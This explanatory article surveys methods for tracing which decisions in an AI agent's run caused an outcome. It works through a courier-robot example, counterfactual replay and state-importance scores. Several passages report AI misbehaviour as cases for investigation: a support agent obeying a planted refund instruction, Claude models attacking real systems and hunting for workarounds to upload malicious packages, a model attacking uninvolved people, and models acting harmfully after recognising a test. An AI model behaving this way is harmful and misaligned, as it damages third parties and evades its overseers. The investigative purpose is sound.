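# Assigning causal responsibility for an agent's outcome to the decisions along its trajectory

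## The question and a small example

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that picks its own actions, one after another, to pursue a task. Examples include a delivery robot and a language model that searches the web, runs code and edits files until it finishes the job or runs out of budget. When the result is bad, people usually want to know which of the agent's decisions caused it. Assigning causal responsibility means finding the decisions in one recorded sequence that caused the outcome and, where possible, working out how much each contributed.

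Luck and the length of the sequence make it hard to tell which decisions caused an outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how language-model agents learn from success and failure, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. Such agents typically get a single mark at the end, for success or failure. Chance events outside the agent's control also affect that mark. When a task fails, many of the turns may have had nothing to do with the failure, and a few may have made it more likely.

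Two bodies of theory are relevant to this problem. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, provides terms for describing how good a situation or an action is on average. The theory of causal models, developed across statistics, computer science and philosophy, adds terms for what would have happened if something had been different. An example of a robot with only two decisions to make is enough to introduce both.

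### A courier with two decisions

A courier robot has a parcel to deliver. At a crossing, s1, it can wait for the traffic to clear or go at once. Going at once ends in a crash with probability 0.9. If the robot gets across, it comes to a fork, s2, and takes either a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is open with probability 0.9 and the tunnel with probability 0.8. The robot finds out whether its route is open only on arrival, when it is too late to try the other one. It delivers the parcel if the route is open and fails if the route is closed or it crashes at the crossing.

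The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to pick an action based on what it has seen. Under this policy, the robot always waits at the crossing, and at the fork it takes the bridge 75% of the time and the tunnel 25%. A *trajectory*, or run, is the recorded sequence of states and actions, ending in an outcome. In the run under study, the robot waits, takes the bridge, finds it closed and fails to deliver.

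(A purist would object to calling s2 a state. Strictly, a state is a complete description of the world, and s2 leaves out whether the bridge is open, so it is really an observation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory page on reinforcement learning, admits that the field's notation is loose on this point.)

Suppose a delivery scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the expected reward is the chance of delivery. The *state value* V(s) is the expected reward from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not its policy would have chosen a, and then follows the policy. V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how often the policy takes each action there.

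At the fork, Q(s2, bridge) is 0.9 and Q(s2, tunnel) is 0.8, so

V(s2) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.675 + 0.2 = 0.875.

Waiting at the crossing always gets the robot to the fork, so Q(s1, wait) = V(s2) = 0.875. Going gets it there one time in ten:

Q(s1, go) = 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.0875.

The policy always waits, so V(s1) is also 0.875. The last quantity, the *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

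| State | Action | How often the policy takes it | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | wait | 100% | 0.875 | 0 |
| s1 | go | 0% | 0.0875 | −0.7875 |
| s2 | bridge | 75% | 0.9 | +0.025 |
| s2 | tunnel | 25% | 0.8 | −0.075 |

Waiting is ten times better than going, but its advantage is exactly zero because the advantage compares an action with what the agent usually does, and this robot always waits. The failed run also contains no action with a negative advantage, meaning that the robot did nothing worse than usual even though the parcel didn't arrive.

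### What would have happened otherwise

V and Q average over all possible chance outcomes, so these numbers would be the same if the parcel had arrived. In the failed run, the chance outcomes were already fixed, and the bridge was closed. The 0.8 is how often the tunnel is open, so we can't infer from it whether the tunnel was open on that trip.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, make the point for decision processes in general. An analyst can know the probability of every possible next state and still be unable to infer which one would have followed a different action in a given trajectory. To address this, they follow earlier work in reinforcement learning and rewrite the process as a *structural causal model*, or SCM. An SCM has one equation for each variable,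 which defines it as a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains how causal models work using a gas grill, a simple example with no randomness. The flame equals the gas level (0 for off, up to 3 for high) multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well any meat on the grill cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the meat comes out well done.

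An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and lets its effects follow. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with "flame = low" and leave the other equations unchanged. Solving the equations again gives rare meat. The gas level stays on high because an intervention on the flame changes only the flame and its effects, not its causes. "Had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare" is a *counterfactual*, and an analyst with the equations can check it.

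For an agent, the modeller puts everything that happens by chance into the noise terms. Fix their values and exactly one trajectory follows. A counterfactual about a run keeps the noise of that run, changes one action by intervention and works out the rest. The courier's equations, in words, are these:

- First action: wait, whatever the noise.
- Reaching the fork: yes after waiting; after going, only if the traffic happens to leave a gap, which it does one time in ten.
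- Second action: the bridge if the robot's internal random draw lands in the first 75% of its range, otherwise the tunnel.
- Delivery: yes if the robot reaches the fork and the route it picks is open.

Four things here are random: the traffic, the internal draw, the bridge and the tunnel. An investigator who reads the record of the failed run learns that the draw came out "bridge" and that the bridge was closed. The record doesn't show the state of the tunnel, or whether the traffic had a gap, because the robot never tried.

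So the answer to a counterfactual question can itself be a probability, because the record of what happened is incomplete. This differs from the uncertainty in V, which exists because the future is open. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of sepsis care, in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient together and the treatment fails. It estimates that if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. That figure applies to this one simulated patient, given everything that had already happened to them, and is weak evidence about how patients fare on average.

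The modeller also has to make choices that V and Q don't determine. For example, the bridge and the tunnel might close for unrelated repairs, or any flood that shuts the bridge might also shut the tunnel. Both cases fit the 0.9 and 0.8 and give the same values in the table, but in the second case, switching to the tunnel would not have helped when the bridge was closed. The courier example assumes that the closures are independent, which one failed delivery cannot confirm.

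### Credit assignment in training

Reinforcement learning has a similar-sounding problem, called the *credit assignment problem*. In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions that went into it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. A training algorithm uses the estimate to determine which actions to make more likely next time, and the estimate can work well for this purpose while being wrong about any single run.

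GRPO, a common method for training language models, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage, based on how the whole attempt turned out. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. This doesn't show which action caused the failure, but it works as a training signal, at least on shorter trajectories. That is probably because correct actions also appear in successful attempts, so over enough attempts the undeserved penalties tend to be offset.

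*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses counterfactuals to assign credit to each action, so that an action with no effect on the outcome gets no credit. It proves that replacing the raw outcome with these credits does not change the expected *policy gradient*, which is the average direction in which training pushes the policy. Two very different ways of assigning credit to the same actions can therefore have the same effect on training, on average.

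Their experiments also suggest that correct credit helps learning, mainly by reducing the effect of noise, and that an agent can learn well from incorrect credit when there is little noise. In one task of 100 steps, the first action picks a branch. The last action decides the reward on the "skill" branch, while a coin toss decides it on the "luck" branch, so the last action should get no credit for a lucky win. None of the established methods they examined assigned all the credit correctly. Even so, when no noise was added to the rewards, several of those methods learned the task as well as the causal method or better. When the experimenters added enough noise, the causal method beat all the others.

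A related criticism applies to Q values. Pignatelli and colleagues describe them as a measure of statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which is easier to learn than causal influence but limited to roughly what an agent needs to choose well. They illustrate the difference with a toy problem in which the first move determines the outcome. No later move can change it, so every later move is optimal but contributes nothing.

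Someone investigating an incident has only one run to study, so mistakes can't cancel out over thousands of runs as they can for a training algorithm. For this reason, Triantafyllou and colleagues, in their 2022 work on actual causes, aim for accountability rather than learning efficiency.

### Three questions in one

Even if we set training aside, "which decision caused the outcome?" combines three questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

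One question is where choices matter in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts the claim that drowsy driving causes crashes with the claim that the drought caused the famine. The first is about a kind of event (type causation) and the second is about a particular event (token causation). The general question is easy to answer for the courier, because a bad choice at the crossing is far worse than a bad choice at the fork. Researchers have several formulas for turning such a difference into an importance score. But this answer is the same for every run, including the successful ones. Similarly, drowsy driving causes crashes in general, but it isn't what caused the damage when a tree falls on a drowsy driver's car stopped at a red light.

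Another question is which decision made the difference in this run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory. Lewis wrote that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it.

Chance complicates this. In an example adapted from Lewis, a bomb explodes if a Geiger counter near a radioactive source clicks a certain number of times within ten minutes, and a dial sets that number. Someone lowers the number, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was surely a cause, but the bomb might have exploded anyway, though that would have been very unlikely. Lewis therefore widened his definition to include events without which the outcome would have been much less likely.

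For the courier, the two ways of making a difference conflict. Before the robot left the fork, the bridge had a 10% risk of failure and the tunnel 20%, so taking the bridge halved the risk. But the delivery stopped on the bridge.

"Without it" also needs to be defined. Without the decision to take the bridge, the robot could take the tunnel, or it could draw again from its policy and quite possibly end up at the bridge anyway. Li and colleagues include this choice of baseline in their definition, so an action earns credit only in comparison with a stated alternative behavior.

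The remaining question is who is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral from causal responsibility. Fault requires a causal finding and also a standard of conduct that somebody failed to meet. A dispatcher who ignored a closure notice might be at fault for the lost delivery even though the robot made all the choices. The word "responsibility" is ambiguous here because researchers on causation also use it without implying fault. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022), for example, use an agent's degree of responsibility to mean the extent to which its actions were critical to the outcome.

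The courier robot waited, took the bridge, found it closed and did not deliver. Which decision, if any, caused the failure? One person will blame the decision to take the bridge, since the tunnel was probably open. Another will say that no decision caused the failure, because the robot took the better option both times and was unlucky.

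## Setting up the analysis

Two analysts can study the same run and correctly blame different decisions if they define the outcome differently or compare the decisions with different alternatives. Before calculating anything, an analyst has to define the outcome, choose the alternatives, and find out whether the run can be repeated. The last of these is harder than it sounds for a language-model agent.

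### Stating the outcome

The outcome has to be a condition that someone can check, and "the delivery went badly" is too vague. Suppose the courier's customer wants the parcel by noon, so the outcome is whether the robot delivers it by then. If the robot waits at the crossing, it reaches the fork at 11:58. If it goes at once and makes it across, it reaches the fork at 11:45. Either route from the fork takes five minutes, so waiting makes the parcel three minutes late.

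The failed run ended at the closed bridge. If the outcome is "the parcel never arrived", the choice at the fork is the obvious candidate for the cause. If the outcome is "the parcel wasn't there by noon", that choice made no difference, because the parcel would have arrived at 12:03 at the earliest, even through the tunnel.

Now suppose the bridge had been open and the parcel had arrived at 12:03. The robot would have delivered it late rather than not at all. The wait would have caused the delay, and the choice of route would not have contributed to it.

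Even "late" has to be defined so that it makes sense for the runs that didn't happen as well as for the one that did. If it means "the parcel arrived after noon", a robot that goes at once and crashes isn't late, because its parcel never arrives, so going at once would certainly have prevented the outcome. If it means "the customer had no parcel at noon", going at once would have prevented the outcome only if the traffic had left a gap, which happens one time in ten.

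*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that changes one step of a software agent's run and lets the agent continue from there. The user supplies an outcome function, which scores a whole trajectory from 0 to 1. Shah recommends using a fixed rule for this function rather than a language model judge, because the judge adds its own noise.

A fixed rule can still check the wrong thing. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failed runs by teams of language-model agents on web tasks. One task asked how often New Year's Eve had been snowy in Chicago between 2014 and 2023, but the pages the agents extracted didn't contain the weather observations. On a fresh attempt, the agents answered 30%, acknowledging that they were relying on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. An analyst who defines the outcome as benchmark acceptance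 would conclude that the new attempt fixed the failure, even though the agents still didn't have the data.

### Choosing the unit

A decision is one action at one point in the trajectory, but a language-model agent's output can be divided into actions in several ways. An action could be a single token, a sentence of reasoning, a tool call (a request to run a function, such as a search or a payment), or a plan that takes many calls to carry out.

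Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The money moves at the tool call, but Shah calls it a category error to blame that step, because the call only carried out a decision from the step before. An analyst who counts only tool calls as units can't reach this conclusion.

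One solution is to treat each stretch of reasoning as part of the action it leads to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The investigators number each block of reasoning by the action that follows it, so the reasoning for action 100 is whatever the model wrote between actions 99 and 100. They warn that models don't always include everything relevant in their written reasoning. The outcome may therefore have been settled before the model wrote down its decision.

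Tokens are usually too small to treat as separate decisions. Once a model has written the first half of a tool's name, the rest is nearly determined, and changing it is more likely to produce a typo than a different decision.

A single tool call can also be too small a unit to analyze. In one of the incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the address, so it tried to find money for the number. Anthropic reports that when this failed, the model found a free disposable email provider. Changing any one of these calls would probably have made little difference, because the model kept looking for other ways to do the same thing. The plan to upload the package is a better unit for explaining the attack.

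The best unit of analysis also depends on what someone could change. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an agent that received a request for a trade worth about $1,000 and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The agent confused dollars with shares before the sale, but a cap inside the trading tool would block the order regardless of the agent's reasoning. The tool call is therefore a suitable unit for an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat.

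### Choosing the baseline

A decision makes a difference only in comparison with some alternative, and the choice of alternative changes the question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Alternative for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | Did it matter that the agent chose rather than acting at random? | Pick one of its tools at random |
| The agent's usual conduct | Did this particular choice matter, given how this agent tends to behave? | Let the same model decide again |
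| A reference policy | Did the agent do better or worse than another agent would have? | Let a different model decide |
| What a rule required | Would following the rule have prevented the outcome? | Pass the request to a person, if company rules say so |

Li and colleagues include a baseline in their definition of credit, and their results on DoorKey, a small grid puzzle, show how much the choice of baseline matters. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and they scored one perfect run of 13 steps. With random actions as the baseline, the steps received nearly equal credit because every one had to be right, though credit tapered off after the door. They then switched the baseline to a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door received almost no credit, since the navigator would have taken them anyway. The credit went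 to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong.

Comparing an agent's decision with what it usually does reveals lapses but misses bad habits. If the refund agent obeys planted instructions every time, letting it decide again changes nothing, so the decision gets no blame. The courier's wait had an advantage of zero for the same reason. The comparison can also reduce the credit for a good decision. In another incident Anthropic investigated, an internal research model concluded that the systems it was attacking were real, and stopped. When the investigators reran the model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

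A rule can serve as a baseline only if it specifies an action. "Pass refunds above $100 to a person" specifies one, but "take reasonable care" leaves the analyst to decide what the agent should have done. The agent may also have followed the rule, in which case there is no departure to test. This would be true of the courier if its instructions were to prefer the bridge.

### Making the run replayable

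To test an alternative decision, the analyst has to restore the agent to its state just before the original decision. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "replay": running a live model again on the recorded inputs, which may produce different outputs, and reconstructing the old run from stored responses, which can be exact but produces nothing new. Testing a changed decision usually requires both, with stored responses up to the decision and a live agent after it.

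The record must include the exact model version and its settings, the full prompt and message history, every tool call with its result, the starting state of the environment and the state of any random number generator. Chawla and Koul's tool saves the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. The saved copy is faithful only if the output depends on the recorded input alone, which is not true of a tool that also reads a clock or a live database. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that catches such cases. If a step reads the clock, for example, the replay fails and the software reports which event was responsible.

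The model itself is harder to make repeatable. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it picks one. Hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, often give different text for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the model takes the most probable token and the text should be the same every time.

The reason is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the computation can be repeatable for a given batch while one customer's result still depends on which batch the request lands in. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose analysis Willison (2025)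 quotes, considers this the main reason that hosted models vary. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after it builds on different text.

Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts a random number generator, controls the random draws but not the rounding. Providers also change their systems without notice, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), so an investigator may not be able to run the same model a month later.

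The variation is worst where the model could easily have produced a different token, which is also where an investigator most needs a repeatable answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation for single tokens and found that it hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Luan and colleagues tested how often whole runs repeat their outcome when restarted. They restarted 536 failed runs three times each at temperature 0, and 67.97% of the restarts reproduced the original failure. They also restarted 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. If an analyst changes a decision, restarts the whole run and sees a different result, that is therefore weak evidence that the decision caused the original outcome.

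Replaying the stored responses up to the point of failure and then running live raised the reproduction rate to 80.78%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded events and about 26 points when it reused nine or more. Part of the remaining gap came from the outside world. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original agent's request but refused the replayed one with a "too many requests" error.

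Tools add another difficulty because results are stored only for calls the agent made. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on recorded tool results, returns an error for any call without a recorded counterpart, so an agent that takes a truly new route fails. This is a reasonable way to keep scores comparable, but it would bias an investigation. If every alternative to the original decision fails because of missing data, the original decision looks harmless.

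Live tools avoid this problem, but they have real effects. Rerunning the refund agent twenty times with a live payment tool could send twenty refunds. Chawla and Koul advise pointing destructive tools at a sandbox, an isolated copy where they can't damage anything real, and Shah's demonstrations use mock tools throughout.

Some incidents can only be studied in a replica. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Nobody could responsibly repeat this on the people concerned, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the original test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. However, models can recognise a replica. When Anthropic tested newer models in a simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment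 was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

### Checking that the replay is faithful

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that a recording can look complete and still restore the wrong situation, and proposes a standard of evidence to address this.

The analysis concerns claims that an agent failed because of something in its history, such as an early mistake that stayed in its transcript. Researchers often base such claims on labels that a person or a model assigns after reading finished runs, but counting these labels can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp classified unsafe runs from a collection of 24,000 runs, many of which had malicious text planted in the agent's inputs. In 84.9% of the unsafe runs they could classify, the text arrived in a response from a service rather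 than through local files, memory or tool descriptions. But 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the text that way, so a similar share would be expected even if the route made no difference. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that service responses are more or less dangerous than the other routes.

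They argue that the investigator should instead freeze the run partway through, change only the history that the agent sees, and let it continue. They name four kinds of change:

- **Healed history:** correct the earlier errors, or substitute a history without them.
- **Provenance swap:** keep the text identical but attribute it to a different source, such as a user instead of the agent itself.
- **Placebo history:** substitute harmless or idealized text with the same number of tokens and turns, to see whether length alone is the problem.
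- **Counterfactual injection:** insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

All four have precedents. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model's rate of explicitly correcting them rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Editing the history doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the refund agent has sent the money, a healed transcript shows no payment even though the money is gone, so the agent continues from a situation that could never have occurred. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart the run from before it.

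The method also assumes that the frozen state is the one the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to measure how well this holds and report a *replay certificate*, which is the rate at which continuations from the restored state agree with a reference run under a fixed test policy. How closely the replay must match depends on the question. Determining whether the tunnel would have worked on that trip requires a replay that matches the original event by event, while determining whether it usually works from that state requires only that the results of restarts be distributed like those of the real system. None of the existing methods they reviewed that rerun agents from a midpoint reports such a measurement.

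In their own test, they saved 24 mid-run states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script containing the right answers made all the decisions. They restored each state five times and compared *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any of the saved data changes. For all 24 states, the five copies had identical hashes and went on to behave identically.

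The copies often diverged from the live run continuing from the same point. With a separate seed for each state, they diverged in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate. With the benchmark's single fixed seed, they diverged in 18 and 24 states, respectively.

The snapshot didn't include the program's position in its stream of random numbers, a long sequence that the seed determines completely. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used up part of its stream, but every restored copy started again from the beginning. The copies therefore drew the same numbers as each other and different numbers from the live run. The hash couldn't reveal this because the position wasn't in the snapshot. In the courier example, this would be like restoring the robot to the fork and drawing again for whether the bridge is open. Five copies might all find it open, and none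 of them would reproduce the run that failed.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position of the stream and restored it with everything else, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Re-executing the recorded steps from the start with the same seed worked equally well. It is safer to compare restored copies with the original run than with each other, because comparing them with each other can miss an error they share.

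The test didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show whether a slip like this would change a model's decisions. The final grade was also the same in every run, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. The slip therefore wouldn't have affected an investigator who cared only about the grade, but one asking which call failed, and when, would have got wrong answers in most states at the higher failure rate.

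An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, at temperature 1, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Four replies is a small sample, but the result fits what is known about rounding and batches. An investigator who doesn't control the server will usually have to restart the agent many times and compare how often each result occurs.

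## Scoring states by how much the choice of action matters

An analyst who can't replay a run can still ask where in the task a bad choice would do the most damage. An *importance score* measures how much the choice of action in a state affects expected reward, regardless of what happened in a particular run. Researchers devised most of these scores to train agents faster or to show people how an agent behaves, rather than to assign responsibility for an outcome.

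### The gap between the best and the worst action

The simplest score subtracts the lowest Q value in a state from the highest:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a available in s.

If every action has the same expected reward, the gap is zero and the choice doesn't matter. At the courier's crossing the gap is 0.875 − 0.0875 = 0.7875. At the fork it is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the gap to ration advice. A trained agent watches a beginner learn a task and can tell it what to do only a fixed number of times. In games, the wrong move loses in some states and makes little difference in others, so the teacher saves its advice for states where the gap exceeds a threshold. They credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to estimate a learner's confidence.

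Torrey and Taylor also distinguished important states from mistakes. A teacher who gives advice in every important state wastes it whenever the student was already going to choose correctly. In a variant called mistake correcting, the student announces its move first, and the teacher steps in only if the state is important and the move is wrong. A teacher who knew the courier's Q values would have had nothing to correct in the failed run, because the robot waited and then took the bridge.

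*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the same gap to help people judge an agent. Its algorithm runs the agent in simulation and makes a summary from short clips around the moments with the widest gaps. For a car, the gap is wide at a highway exit if missing it would cause a long delay, and narrow at a city turn if the next turn gets the car there at about the same time. A second version avoids filling the summary with near-identical scenes.

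They warn that the gap is sensitive to the number of possible actions. Suppose the fork in the courier example also has a boat ramp that would take the robot into the river. The robot never takes the ramp, so its deliveries don't change. But the ramp's Q value is 0, so the gap at the fork rises from 0.1 to 0.9, which is larger than the gap at the crossing. A language-model agent with command-line access could delete all its work at almost any step, so nearly every step looks critical if the comparison is with the worst possible action.

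### Averages, entropy and variance

Comparing the best action with the average one makes the score less sensitive to a single terrible option. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls a state critical if the best Q value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a set threshold. For the original courier, this difference is 0.39 at the crossing and 0.05 at the fork. The boat ramp would raise the difference at the fork to 0.33, still below that at the crossing.

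Their other definition requires only the policy. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. Huang and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of a critical state, on the view that an agent with a strong preference has learned that the choice matters. The courier's entropy is 0 bits at the crossing, where it always waits, and 0.81 bits at the fork, where the maximum is 1.

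This works only if the agent acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. The agent may learn a single fixed action in each state, which would make every state count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy* training, which rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can without losing much reward. Even then, they found Q values more reliable, because an agent can learn to raise its entropy without really varying its behavior. Low entropy is still used as a filter that takes little computation. For example, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) includes it among the criteria for where an alternative trajectory should branch off from the original.

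Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from uncertainty about the result. Before the agent acts, its total reward is uncertain for two reasons: the agent could take different actions, and chance could intervene afterwards. They define importance as the average drop in variance once the action is known, and show that this equals the variance of the Q values:

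Var(reward | s) − average over a of Var(reward | s, a) = variance over a of Q(s, a).

When every action gets equal weight, the variance of the outcome at the courier's crossing is 0.250, and knowing the action removes 0.155 of it, or 62%. At the fork the variance is 0.1275, and knowing the action removes 0.0025, or 2%. The other 98% comes from luck, namely whether the chosen route happens to be open.

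Karino and colleagues tested the score in a maze of 121 squares, divided by a column of cliffs with one gap. The gap got the highest score. When the learning agent mostly took the action it rated best in high-scoring states and explored elsewhere, the median number of steps it needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) defines important states as those that many of the agent's likely paths pass through, such as the doorways between rooms, rather than those where the choice of action matters most. These states help explain where an agent is heading, but a wrong move in a doorway may have almost no effect on the outcome if the agent can step back and try again.

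### Replacing actions to see what breaks

Another approach is to replace some of the agent's choices and see how the reward changes. This requires a simulator, but not the agent's Q values.

A *mask* is a second neural network that decides at each step whether to let the agent act or to substitute a random action. StateMask trains the mask to randomize steps without changing the agent's total reward. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by giving the mask the agent's reward plus a small bonus for every step it randomizes. The importance of a step is then the probability that the mask lets the agent act. If the bonus is 0.1, the mask gains by randomizing the courier's action at the fork, which reduces the chance of delivery by only 0.025. It learns to let the courier act at the crossing, where a random action reduces the chance by 0.39.

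In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) train a mask on video without any record of the actions. One network learns to predict the total reward from the frames, and another learns to hide as many frames as possible while preserving that prediction. The remaining frames count as critical. This could help an investigator who has only a video, but a frame can predict an outcome without containing a choice. For example, a frame showing the courier robot in front of the closed bridge predicts failure, even though the robot has nothing left to decide at that point.

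In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) apply a bug-finding technique called *spectrum-based fault localization* to an agent's decisions. The technique runs a program through many tests, records which lines each test executes, and ranks a line as more suspicious if it is executed more often in failing tests than in passing ones. For an agent, they choose a pass condition and a simple default action, such as "repeat the previous action". They then run the agent many times, substituting the default in a random selection of the states it visits. For each state, they count the passes and failures when the agent's own choice was kept and when it was replaced.

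For the courier, let the default be a random action, and let it replace the robot's choice half the time at each decision. These are the expected results of 1,000 runs, of which about 775 reach the fork:

| Decision | Robot's choice | Delivered | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | kept | 431 | 69 |
| Crossing | replaced | 237 | 263 |
| Fork | kept | 339 | 48 |
| Fork | replaced | 329 | 58 |

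Several formulas turn such counts into a score, and Pouget and colleagues combine four. One of them, Tarantula, compares the shares of passing and failing runs in which a piece of code was active. Applied to decisions, the score for contribution to success is the share of successful runs that kept the robot's choice, divided by the sum of that share and the share of failed runs that kept it. A score of 0.5 means no association between keeping the choice and success. The crossing scores 0.76 and the fork 0.53.

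### Causal policy ranking

Counting passes and failures is a statistical method, and McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, propose an explicitly causal replacement. They apply Lewis's counterfactual account of causation, treating a decision as the cause and the reward as its effect, and score a decision by changing it alone:

C(s, a) = expected reward if the agent takes a in s − expected reward if it takes a random action in s,

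with the agent following its usual policy at every other step. Waiting at the crossing scores 0.875 − 0.481 = 0.394, and taking the bridge scores 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. (This is a simpler quantity than the formal degree of responsibility that Chockler defined with Joseph Halpern.)

Fault localization disrupts many decisions in the same run, so it measures each one against a background of partly random behavior. Causal policy ranking keeps the rest of the policy intact when it tests a decision, which makes the result easier to interpret but can hide the importance of decisions that back each other up. If an agent has two chances to pick up a key, randomizing either one alone does little harm, so both look unimportant. McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations to future work.

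In 20 small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, the causal ranking performed about as well overall as the fault localization ranking. This is unsurprising because fault localization also replaces actions at random, so its counts already reflect the effects of those replacements.

Another important drawback of the borrowed definition is that C, like Q, is built from averages, so it no longer concerns a particular event. It supports only a causal claim about the policy, that waiting at the crossing raises the courier's delivery rate by 39 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

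### The courier's scores

| Score | Crossing | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Best Q minus worst Q | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Best Q minus average Q | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Loss when a random action replaces the robot's usual choice | 0.39 | 0.025 |
| Variance of Q, all actions weighted equally | 0.155 | 0.0025 |
| Entropy in bits (low means critical) | 0 | 0.81 |
| Fault localization (Tarantula) | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Every score in the table ranks the crossing first. The robot correctly waited there and reached the fork safely. An analyst who used the ranking to find the decision at fault would start with the one that is easiest to rule out.

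Like V and Q, these scores are the same whether or not the parcel arrives, and a refined formula of the same kind would have the same problem. For example, *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole run by multiplying the Q gap at each step by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then averaging over the run. If V is the estimate, the courier's failed run scores the same as a successful run over the bridge, because both contain the same two decisions.

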